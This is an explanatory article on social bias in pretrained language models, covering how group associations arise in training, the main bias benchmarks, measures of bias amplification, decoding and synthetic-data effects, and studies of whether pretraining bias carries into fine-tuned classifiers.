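# Bias amplification in pretrained language models, and reducing it through data augmentation and token-level methods

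## How a language model learns group associations, and what counts as bias

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each word is to appear in a text. Chatbots use language models, as do many programs that translate documents, sort job applications or remove abusive comments. The models learn from text that people wrote and pick up its associations between social groups and traits, such as surgeons with men, nurses with women, and Muslims with violence. "Bias" refers both to these associations and to their possible results, such as a recruiting program that overlooks women who are surgeons, or a filter that deletes a harmless comment because it contains the word "gay". Developers can reduce bias in two main ways. They can find and neutralise the words that carry an association, or they can train the model on text in which they have swapped the references to groups.

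### Learning from what occurs together

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Common words usually have their own token, while rare ones are split into pieces. This matters for bias because a model can infer a group from spelling alone. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Laquisha", an uncommon spelling similar enough to "Lakeisha" and "Keisha" that a model can attach the same demographic associations to it.

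Training is a guessing exercise. In next-word prediction, which underlies today's chatbots, the model receives the beginning of a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In masked-word prediction, which earlier models such as Google's BERT used, the developers hide words in a text and the model guesses them from the words on both sides. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, write the next-word case as

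P(w | c) = exp(e(w) · f(c)) / Σ exp(e(v) · f(c))

Here c is the text so far, f(c) is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents it, e(w) is the vector for the token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A token gets a high probability when its vector points in a similar direction to f(c). Training adjusts all these numbers to give more probability to the tokens that came next in the training text.

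Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences beginning "The surgeon said that", and 80 continue with "he" and 20 with "she". For each sentence, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the pronoun that appears in the text. A model that gives each pronoun 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. One that gives "he" 80% and "she" 20% has an average penalty of 0.50, the lowest possible. Training therefore rewards the model for reproducing the imbalance, just as it rewards learning the harmless link between surgeons and scalpels (an example from Webster (2020), *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models*). A model may also strengthen the imbalance, which researchers call bias amplification.

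The same sentence can contain both useful and unwanted associations. In "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", a test case used by Liang and colleagues, the word "surgery" should make a model more likely to predict "doctor", but the word "man" should not. A remedy has to weaken the link from "man" to "doctor" while leaving the link from "surgery" intact.

Real training text has the same imbalance. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled documents from Dolma, the open dataset of about three trillion tokens used to train the Allen Institute for AI's first OLMo models. They counted male and female words in sentences that mention each of 220 occupations. Only 28 occurred more often with female words than with male words, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

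The same patterns appear in models early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score for favouring stereotyped sentences rose most steeply within the first 7% of pretraining, while general language ability was also growing. They also measured how much more often the words of each stereotype occur together in the training text than chance would predict. This measure was unrelated to the model's scores at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onward, the model tended to favour stereotypes more strongly if they had more support in the text.

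That is a correlation, and it doesn't give developers a simple way to make their data cleaner. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of text, the model trained without Reddit scored closer to neutral on gender in two tests, but its race scores moved in opposite directions on those tests.

### From pretraining to the prompt

During pretraining, a model does the guessing exercise on a very large body of text and acquires its first associations. Later stages can add to or change them.

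Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as biographies labeled with the person's occupation. Those examples can have their own imbalance. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, studied systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers trained those systems on OntoNotes, a text collection in which over 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely to include a job title as mentions of women. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) point out in *StereoSet* that when a fine-tuned system is biased, it is hard to separate the contribution of the task data from that of the pretrained model.

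Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes its two usual parts. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples that include a written description of the task. In preference tuning, they show people two responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and reward the model for producing the kind of response people prefer. Some developers add a round of training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

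The evidence only partly supports post-training's reputation for removing bias. In the OLMo 2 models that Yahia and colleagues followed, stereotype scores stayed nearly level through this stage. They also tested three families of small models by adding noise to the word that names the group, which weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored the clean internal signal, taking it from another version of the same model, before or after post-training. The preference returned about as well as when the signal came from the same version, so post-training seems to leave the underlying representation in place, at least in these models. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

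In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after instruction tuning as in the pretrained version, 2.8 times as high after preference tuning and 3.1 times as high after training on tasks with checkable answers. Some of the initial jump may come from the prompts, since the pretrained version had to continue a first-person opening while the later ones followed an instruction. The uncertainty ranges of the three figures also overlap, so the further rise after instruction tuning is less certain than the initial jump. Despite the overall shift toward women, carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely.

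The two findings can both be true. Yahia and colleagues measured which of two sentences a model makes more probable, whereas the stories show how often women appear. Post-training can raise the share of women in every occupation without changing how occupations rank from "male" to "female". *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports a similar split in other research, where instruction-tuned models often show less explicit bias but implicit bias may persist.

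Finally, the prompt, the text that a user or a company gives the finished model, affects which associations influence the output, though it doesn't change the model itself. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender in the prompt, post-training made the stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the gain was 0.27 standard deviations after instruction tuning and too small to detect after the later stages. This difference between men and women largely disappeared when the prompt left the gender open.

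### Associations, decisions and harms

Intrinsic bias is a group association in a model's vectors or word probabilities before anyone adapts the model to a task. Extrinsic bias is a difference between groups in the decisions or errors of a model doing a particular task. Intrinsic bias does not always produce extrinsic bias. Suppose a pretrained model links "engineer" more closely to men, and a screening program built on it therefore scores the same CV 0.81 under a man's name and 0.78 under a woman's. Both candidates get an interview if the employer interviews everyone above 0.70, but only the man does if the threshold is 0.80.

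Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *BBQ* that a difference in likelihoods does not always change a model's answer. The choice of classification threshold matters so much that *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes measures that do not depend on any single threshold.

Researchers also sort biases by the harm they do. Representational harm, or stereotyping, spreads a demeaning or one-sided picture of a group, as when a model completes a sentence about a gay person with a remark about drugs. Allocation harm arises when a system distributes jobs, credit or services unequally. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) is concerned with allocation harm. Recruiting software has to work out people's occupations from their online biographies, and a surgeon it fails to recognise may never hear of a vacancy.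 Extrinsic bias can do either kind of harm. For example, if a user asks a chatbot which of two strangers is violent and it names the Muslim, the bias is extrinsic but the harm is representational.

### Two standards of fairness

A counterfactual pair is two texts that differ only in the group they refer to, such as "He worked as a doctor" and "She worked as a doctor". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that where identity should have no influence, any difference in the model's responses to the two texts points to bias. One standard of fairness therefore requires the same decision for both texts in every pair.

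Another standard compares whole groups and demands equal error rates. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) applies it to toxicity filters under the name "equality of odds". It requires two measurements. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that a system recognises, which De-Arteaga and colleagues define for a group g and an occupation y as

TPR(g, y) = P(predicted occupation = y | group = g, true occupation = y)

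The TPR gap is the difference in true positive rate between two groups. If a classifier recognises 80 of 100 male surgeons' biographies and 60 of 100 female surgeons', the rates are 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. A gap of zero means that male and female surgeons' biographies are equally likely to be recognised, whatever proportion of surgeons are women.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless or irrelevant cases that a system wrongly flags. If a filter flags 15 of 100 harmless comments containing the word "gay" and 5 of 100 harmless comments that mention no group, the FPR gap is 10 percentage points. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite real filters with disproportionately high false positive rates for "gay" and "homosexual".

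A classifier can give both texts in every counterfactual pair the same label and still have the 20-point gap. For example, it might label a biography "surgeon" whenever the text contains the word "operated", and only then. Changing "he" to "she" would never alter the result. But if 80 of the 100 men's biographies contain "operated" and only 60 of the 100 women's do, the classifier misses 20 men and 40 women, and deleting the pronouns would not change that. "Operated" is a proxy word here, meaning a word that names no group but occurs more often with one group than with another.

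Equal error rates can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. Suppose another classifier identifies surgeons by the word "operated" in men's biographies and by "hospital" in women's. In each group, 70 of the 100 surgeons use the relevant word, and nobody in any other occupation uses either word. Both groups then have a TPR of 70% and an FPR of zero. But if a surgeon's biography contains "operated" and not "hospital", the classifier recognises the surgeon when the text uses "he" and misses the same person when it uses "she". A claim that a method makes a model fair therefore means little unless it specifies the standard of fairness.

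### The main test sets

Six test sets recur in this research, and critics dispute how much some of them measure. Four are used to test how a system performs a task. Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered from the web, contains 397,340 English biographies of people in 28 occupations. A classifier has to name each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence. Researchers then compare its true positive rates for men and women, meaning the share of each group in an occupation that it labels correctly.

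The Wikipedia Talk dataset contains comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia articles, labelled by people as toxic or not. The accompanying test inserts about 50 identity terms into otherwise identical sentences, so any extra false positives for "gay" or "Muslim" must be caused by the word itself.

WinoBias, by Zhao and colleagues, tests whether a system can link a pronoun to the right person. It has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations, such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients." To pass, a system must be as accurate when the right answer goes against the occupation's usual gender as when it matches.

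BBQ, by Parrish and colleagues, contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions on nine categories of bias, including age, disability and religion. Each question appears in two versions. The first gives too little information to answer, so "unknown" is correct. The second adds a passage that settles the answer, which tests whether the model follows a stereotype despite the evidence.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use word probabilities to measure intrinsic bias. StereoSet, by Nadeem and colleagues, has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless option. An ideal model ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype in 50% of items, and a meaningful option above the meaningless one in every item.

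CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia and colleagues, has 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the words that identify the group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the shared words a higher probability in the more stereotyped sentence. The neutral score is also 50%.

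## When a model amplifies a bias instead of repeating it

Bias amplification means that a group association is stronger in a model's output than in a stated reference, usually the training data. For example, if 80% of the training sentences that begin "The surgeon said that" continue with "he", a model that writes "he" 80% of the time repeats the imbalance, while one that writes "he" 95% of the time amplifies it.

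### The bias score

The standard measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, by the five researchers who built WinoBias a year later. Their models labelled images, though the measure also works for text. In one task, a model named the activity in a photograph and filled its roles, including the agent, who is the person doing the activity. For an output o, such as "cooking", and a group g, such as men, the bias score is

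b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of times o and g occur together, and the sum runs over every group g′. With two genders, b(cooking, man) is simply the share of cooking agents who are men. Zhao and colleagues calculated the score once from the training labels, as b\*, and once from the model's predictions on new images, as b̃. Mean amplification is

(1 / |O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)], summed over the pairs with b\*(o, g) > 1 / |G|

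where |O| is the number of outputs and |G| the number of groups. With two genders, the condition selects whichever gender has more than half of an activity's agents in the training data. The result is the average growth of the majority's share.

Men filled 33% of the agent roles for cooking in the training data and 16% in the predictions. Across 212 verbs, mean amplification was 0.050, or five percentage points, and it was 0.072 for verbs with a training bias above 0.7 toward either gender. Only 46% of the verbs showed any amplification, but for some it was large. Men's share of the agents for "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, and their share for "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%.

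Zhao and colleagues then tried to hold the predictions to the training ratios. A model normally chooses the best labels for each image separately. They added a constraint on the whole set of images, which for each verb requires

b\* − 0.05 ≤ agents labelled as men / agents labelled as men or women ≤ b\* + 0.05

Solving this for thousands of images at once is impractical, so their algorithm works in rounds. It labels every image, finds the verbs that break the limit, lowers the score of the overrepresented gender for those verbs, and labels the images again, up to 100 times. Labels change first where the model's scores for the competing options were nearly equal. On test images, the method reduced mean amplification by 40.5% for activities (from 0.042 to 0.025). In another task, where a model named the objects in a photograph, the reduction was 47.5% (from 0.040 to 0.021). Accuracy hardly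 changed.

After the repair, 102 verbs still broke the limit on the test images, down from 149. The constraint also only returns the predictions to the training ratio, so a system that satisfies it perfectly still predicts women in two thirds of cooking scenes.

### Why a bias grows

A bias can grow when a system has to give one answer on weak evidence, even if it guesses as accurately as possible. Suppose 90 photographs of cooking show 60 women and 30 men, and the person's gender is clear in half the photographs of each group. For the other 45, the most accurate policy is to answer "woman" every time, which is right in 30 cases and wrong in 15. The system then reports 75 women and 15 men, raising women's share from 67% to 83%.

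A language model faces the same choice at each word. Training gives it a probability for every token, and a decoding rule then picks one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Between them lies a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities before the draw:

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

Suppose "she" follows an ambiguous context 70% of the time in the training data and "he" 30%, and the model has learned these probabilities exactly. Sampling at temperature 1 produces "she" 70% of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares each probability and renormalizes, so "she" rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. Greedy decoding always picks "she". The model's learned probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the amplification comes entirely from the decoding rule.

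Machine translation gives a real example. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared sampling with beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and outputs the most probable sentence it finds. In translations from German to English, sampling recovered 35% of the uses of "she" in the human translations, and beam search recovered 4%. That comparison probably overstates the difference, because they matched the two systems on translation quality by using a barely trained model for beam search. Their fully trained models give cleaner evidence that lowering the temperature moves the output toward whichever pronouns are more common in the training text. These were the male pronouns in English and "sie" in German, which they counted as female but which also means "they" and "you".

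The effect is often smaller than in the worked example. In a Qwen model tested in *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), greedy decoding raised the female share only from 78.6% to 81.7%. The worked example assumes that the model is equally unsure in every context. If a model is almost certain of "she" in 79 contexts out of 100 and almost certain of "he" in the other 21, always choosing the most likely word barely changes the female share.

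The same work found a more persistent effect in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. Some decoding rules for these models reject a proposed word more often when it is unlikely. With such a rule, the output of LLaDA, one of these models, was more lopsided than its own probabilities at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3.

A lower temperature favours a model's likeliest answer, which is not always the stereotyped one, so no single temperature is safest for every model and test. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how often models wrote biased computer code. As the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.2, CodeLlama's rate rose from 28.5% to 65.2%, but codechat-bison's rate fell to 19.4%. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), raising the temperature cut the bias rate of standard models from 0.51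 to 0.43 but made their code worse, while a model with built-in reasoning barely changed. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite for statements about Nepali society: agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went from 0 to 1. That would make sense if the models' likeliest response was to disagree. Beam search, which also favours likely text, had relatively low bias on several measures in *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021).

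Decoding cannot explain all amplification, because sampling at temperature 1 does not sharpen the model's probabilities. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models answering survey questions at low temperatures sometimes gave nearly the same response every time, and higher temperatures restored much of the variety. But in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), two models that had lost variety through preference tuning did not regain it at temperature 1, because the loss was already in their probabilities.

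### Base rates and the direction of prediction

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the object predictions from *Men Also Like Shopping* and found serious faults in its measure of bias amplification. The measure ignores base rates, meaning how common each group is in the data. Because the photographs contained about 2.5 times as many men as women, men made up 56% of the people in photographs with ovens, and the measure treats "oven" as a male object. Yet men appeared with ovens less often than they would by chance. When the trained model linked ovens more closely to women, men's share of the oven photographs fell by 10 percentage points, which the measure records as a reduction in bias.

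It also mixes two directions of prediction. A system may wrongly report a keyboard in a photograph of a man, or wrongly label a person photographed with a keyboard as a man. Men's share of keyboard photographs rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. When Wang and Russakovsky separated the two directions, they found that the model reported keyboards in too few photographs of men, 0.20% instead of 0.32%. But it labelled the person as a man in 78% of the photographs that contained a keyboard, when the true figure was 70%. The fault was in how the system recognised gender, so adjusting the keyboard detector would not have fixed it.

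Their replacement measures each direction separately. As Wang and Russakovsky define it, for groups A and tasks T (such as "contains an oven"),

BiasAmp = (1 / (|A| |T|)) Σ [yΔ + (1 − y)(−Δ)]

where y is 1 if P(A, T) > P(A) P(T), and 0 otherwise. With a hat marking a prediction, Δ is

- P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A), when the group influences the predicted task
- P(Â | T) − P(A | T), when the task influences the predicted group

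The condition on y is whether the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, which accounts for base rates. If they occur together less often than chance, the sign of Δ flips, so a weak link that becomes weaker also counts as amplification.

The two measures disagree on one of their invented datasets, recast here as photographs. There are 90 photographs of men, 30 of them with an oven, and 30 photographs of women, 20 of them with an oven. A model identifies everyone's gender correctly but reports an oven in every photograph of a woman and in none of a man. The older measure treats "oven" as a male object because men are in 30 of the 50 oven photographs. Their share drops from 60% to zero in the model's predictions, so the score is −0.6. Under the directional measure, the rate of predicted ovens rises from 2/3 to 1 for women and falls from 1/3 to 0 for men. Both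 changes count as amplification, and the score is +0.33.

The older measure can also give different scores to equal distortions. Suppose 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women are doing some activity. If a model misses the activity for those 10 women, the score is 0.2. If it instead predicts the activity for the 10 men who are not doing it, the score is 0.033. The directional measure gives 0.1 in both cases.

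Most of the measured amplification came from the object model labelling too many people as men overall, not from stereotypes about particular objects. The original model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold for answering "man" until the predicted share matched the expected one, mean amplification on the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The corpus-level constraint had reduced it only to 0.021.

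Neither measure assesses whether the training data are a fair target. A perfectly accurate model has zero amplification however unequal the data are, which is why Wang and Russakovsky consider other measures better suited to judging how a system distributes resources. They also found that retraining a model from a different random starting point can change its fairness scores considerably while hardly affecting its accuracy, so a result from one training run is weak evidence.

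The distinction between directions matters for text too. When a model continues "The nurse said that" with a pronoun, it predicts gender from occupation. When it predicts someone's occupation from a biography, the person's gender may influence the prediction. Studies that compare generated text with a corpus or with labour statistics mostly measure how occupation influences the gender a model predicts.

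### Stronger than what?

Suppose women appear in 25% of the training sentences about an occupation and hold 45% of the jobs, and a model makes 35% of its fictional workers women. The model leans toward men less than its training text does, but more than the actual workforce does. Both comparisons are valid, so anyone who says the model amplifies or reduces the bias needs to specify which one they mean.

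Thaler and colleagues compared three versions of the first OLMo model with a sample of its training text. The models wrote more than three million long-form responses about the same 220 occupations, and the researchers kept those that contained words for only one gender. The table compares those responses with the training text and, separately, with an even split between men and women.

| | Average change in women's share from the training text | Average distance from an even split |
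|---|---|---|
| Training text | – | 25 points |
| Pretrained model | −8.5 points | 35 points |
| After instruction tuning | +10.5 points | 21 points |
| After preference tuning | +27.1 points | 25 points |

The pretrained model amplified the shortage of women in its training text. The preference-tuned version overcorrected. Women's share was far higher than in the text, but occupations were on average just as far from an even split, and many now skewed female. The right-hand column alone doesn't show this shift toward women.

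An average can also hide sectors where the model weakened an existing association. The pretrained model reduced women's share in every sector except cleaning. In personal care, where the training text leaned toward women, this brought the output closer to an even split (from 8 points away to 2). The model seems to have shifted toward men generally as well as exaggerating particular stereotypes. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in single sentences of the training text but classified whole texts from the models.

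Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3 models with US employment figures for 2025. The models portrayed workers as women more often than women's share of each job would predict, except in the most male-dominated jobs, and post-training widened the excess. In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, the pretrained model showed the same excess for nearly all of them. The instruction-tuning data can't account for the later increase, because female words were only 7.7% more common in it than male words, and most of the 15 occupations in the main test appeared mainly with men. Raising the temperature by one standard deviation, about 0.3, multiplied the odds of a female worker by 0.71, so the low temperatures that many applications use would produce more women.

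The Finnish models in *FinGPT* (2023) produced gender associations closer to the makeup of the national workforce. The developers prompted a 13-billion-parameter model with unfinished sentences of the form "The name of the [professional or occupation holder] was". The gender shares of the resulting names broadly matched labour figures that Statistics Finland published in 2020. The model therefore reproduced occupational segregation without clearly amplifying it relative to the workforce, but this comparison doesn't show whether it amplified bias in its training text.

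Even against a single reference, the overall share of women and the ranking of occupations can support opposite conclusions. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, and men for only five. On average, all ten models used fewer men than would be expected from either the US workforce or people's stereotypes. Yet every model's ranking of the occupations from most female to most male matched the stereotypes more closely than the workforce. For Gemma 2 27B, the rank correlation was 0.72 with stereotypes and 0.62 with employment.

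That difference is less decisive because the stereotype ratings date from 2003, while the official employment figures are twenty years newer. Those figures also combine some jobs that the ratings separate, such as writers and authors, which limits how well any detailed ranking can match them.

Human decision-makers are another possible reference, and probably the most useful one for an employer. A company replacing recruiters with a model needs to know whether the model favours men more than the recruiters did. The ratings Chen and colleagues used don't measure this, because they record which gender people associate with a job, not whom they would hire. Testing for amplification relative to recruiters would require decisions by both the recruiters and the model on the same applications.

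### When models train on model-written text

Much new training text comes from other models, so small distortions may accumulate. The temperature formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a model writes "she" after an ambiguous context with 70% probability, and each new model exactly reproduces the word frequencies in text that the previous one sampled at temperature 0.5. The share of "she" goes from 70% to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%. At temperature 0.9, it reaches about 81% after five rounds. At temperature 1, the expected share stays at 70%, although chance can move it in a small sample.

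Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, tested part of this process with Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. They started with 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had the model write five new ones from each. They repeated this for three generations, ending with 6,250 instructions. They never retrained the model, so the experiment shows how text changes when a model repeatedly rewrites it, but doesn't test the effect of training a model on that text.

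The change in bias depended on how biased the text was initially. One measure was the share of instructions whose vectors were much closer to those of typical male jobs than to those of typical female jobs, or the reverse. This share rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the initial bias was low, but fell from 0.180 to 0.134 when it was medium and from 0.273 to 0.203 when it was high. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model pulls text toward its own level of bias, between 0.11 and 0.13. The direction of each change fits that explanation, but the high-bias text was still well above this range after three generations. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of gender and occupation, did not converge either. It rose from 0.200 to 0.342 with low initial bias and from 0.467 to 0.579 with medium bias, and stayed near 0.54 with high bias.

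They also compared four versions of the text: unchanged, with gender-swapped instructions added (a form of counterfactual data augmentation), with strongly stereotyped instructions removed, and with neutral instructions added to control for the amount of text. For each version, they trained a simple classifier to predict the gender associated with an instruction. The score is the difference between the probabilities the classifier gave to male and female.

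| | Low initial bias | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Gender-swapped versions added | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Stereotyped instructions removed | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Neutral instructions added | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

Gender swapping reduced the average score by 91%. Adding neutral instructions did not, so the improvement didn't come from having more text. Filtering helped when the initial bias was low but doubled the score when it was medium. The score is a poor guide to fairness, though. In unchanged text it was highest where the initial bias was lowest, and pairing every male version with a female one should balance a classifier's predictions almost automatically. The result therefore shows that swapping balances a dataset, but not that a model trained on that dataset would treat men and women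 more equally.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did retrain a model. They began with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers for each of the 28 occupations. In each of five rounds, the model generated new biographies at temperature 0.9 and was then trained on them. In one version, it generated them by continuing from the first 30 tokens of real biographies. They then tested how well the model recognised the occupations of men and women in real biographies, and combined the TPR gaps into one score by averaging their squares.

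The score rose from 13.18 after training on human text to 19.38 after five rounds, with a peak of 20.37 in the fourth. Occupations generally moved toward the existing stereotype, with the model becoming relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men. When Proskurina and colleagues restarted from the same model in every round, so that only the text carried over, the score still rose to 17.92. Training on model-written text was therefore enough to widen the gap, and continuing to train the same model widened it somewhat further.

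They argue that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. After the first round, the score had already risen to 15.84, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was almost unchanged at 42.0%. By the third round MMLU accuracy was down to 35.5%, so the rising score would have given only a short warning. In the version with restarts, the score fell from 17.40 to 14.15 and then rose to 18.34 in consecutive rounds, so small differences between rounds mean little. Not every measure got worse. In the continuously trained model, the preference for stereotyped sentences in CrowS-Pairs ended at 55.6%, slightly closer to neutral than the 57.8% at the start.

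A falling gap can also be a sign that the model is getting worse. In another version, the model saw three human-written biographies as examples and wrote new ones from scratch. The score climbed to 18.82 by the second round and then dropped to 13.45 by the fifth, almost back to where it began. Over the same five rounds, the model's accuracy at naming occupations fell from 80% to 72%, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 24.6%, about the level of random guessing.

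## Whether a pretrained model's bias reaches its decisions

A pretrained model's biases may survive when developers adapt it to a task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call this the bias transfer hypothesis. Under its strong form, stereotypes from pretraining persist through fine-tuning and cause harm in the new task. Under a weaker form, the pretrained model at least mostly determines the harm. If either form is right, repairing a pretrained model once could improve every system built on it; otherwise, each developer has to find and fix the bias in their own system.

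### Altering the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a masked-word model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it to predict people's occupations from biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset, with the pronouns removed, and separately to flag toxic comments in the Wikipedia Talk dataset. For each task, they altered the model before fine-tuning and checked whether the resulting classifier made different errors.

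For the biographies, they measured intrinsic bias with sentences such as "she is a surgeon". The score for an occupation y is

association(y) = log [P(she, y) / P(she)] − log [P(he, y) / P(he)]

P(she, y) is the model's probability for the sentence with "she" and the occupation, and P(she) is its probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing by P(she) corrects for any general preference for one pronoun. A negative score means the model links the occupation to "he". The extrinsic measure is the TPR ratio, the true positive rate for "she" biographies divided by the rate for "he" biographies. For example, rates of 60% and 80% give a ratio of 0.75.

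For the comments, RoBERTa completed sentences about people described by one of 50 identity words, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and another program scored how negative its 20 most likely completions were. The extrinsic measure, the FPR ratio, is the false positive rate for comments containing an identity word divided by the rate for comments in general. A ratio of 3 for "gay" means that the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments with that word three times as often as harmless comments in general. The paper's formula appears reversed, because it gives this ratio only if 1 means "harmless", but the text defines 1 as "toxic".

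Steed and colleagues altered RoBERTa in three ways. They added random noise to its word vectors, replaced all its weights with random numbers (which amounts to skipping pretraining), and, for the biographies, used projection to remove the vectors' gender component, at up to 50 times the standard strength. The table shows the correlation between each altered version's scores and the original's. A correlation of 1 means that both versions' bias was spread across the occupations or identity words in the same proportions, and 0 means no relation.

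| Alteration | Biographies: association | Biographies: TPR ratio | Comments: association | Comments: FPR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Projection at 50 times strength | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |

The top row is the best evidence against the strong form. Without pretraining, the model's associations had nothing in common with the original's. After fine-tuning, its TPR ratios still followed almost the same pattern as the original's, so the biographies alone were enough to produce the gaps.

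The 0.96 for projection is weaker evidence, because the ranking of occupations in the model's own associations also largely survived (0.87). The size of the gaps is more informative, and it stayed about the same at every strength. The classifier remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography.

The comments supported the hypothesis slightly more. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. Skipping pretraining also lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4% on the comments and from 86.3% to 80.4% on the biographies.

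### Two sources of the same bias

In the unaltered model, intrinsic and extrinsic bias did go together, with a correlation of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity words. Steed and colleagues suspected that both came from the culture that produced the pretraining text and the task data. They tested this with a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters when the other is held constant:

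log TPR ratio = β₁ × association + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + adjustments for the sentence template and model version

They reasoned that if the strong form were right, β₁ should be the larger coefficient, but it was much smaller. In the unaltered model, the association score explained about 3% of the variation in the TPR ratio, and adding the share of "she" biographies raised this to 50%. Across all the pretrained versions, a rise of 10 percentage points in that share went with a 6.5% rise in the TPR ratio. Lowering the association score by 0.3, about as much as projection lowered it for nurses, went with a rise of only 0.5%. This small effect had the opposite sign from what they would expect under the strong form, since a weaker link to "she" went with slightly better recognition of women.

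For comments, the pretrained model mattered more. A one-standard-deviation increase in negative completions was associated with a 3.7% rise in false positives. A 10-point increase in the share of a word's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% rise.

Steed and colleagues tried the remedy the regression suggests, which is to balance the biographies. They removed biographies of the more common gender until each occupation had equal numbers, but the TPR ratios hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the originals). Their explanation is that balancing changes how many women appear but not the words around them. The 6.5% figure therefore describes how occupations differ and doesn't predict how much a developer would gain by balancing the data.

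Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the experiment with BERT and reached mostly the same conclusions. Balancing failed again, but removing 75 proxy words reduced the gap in every occupation, which supports the explanation.

For the comments, Steed and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that mentioned an identity word, and did this for models with and without pretraining. The table gives the correlation between the resulting pattern of false positives and the ordinary classifier's.

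| | Mentions kept | All mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

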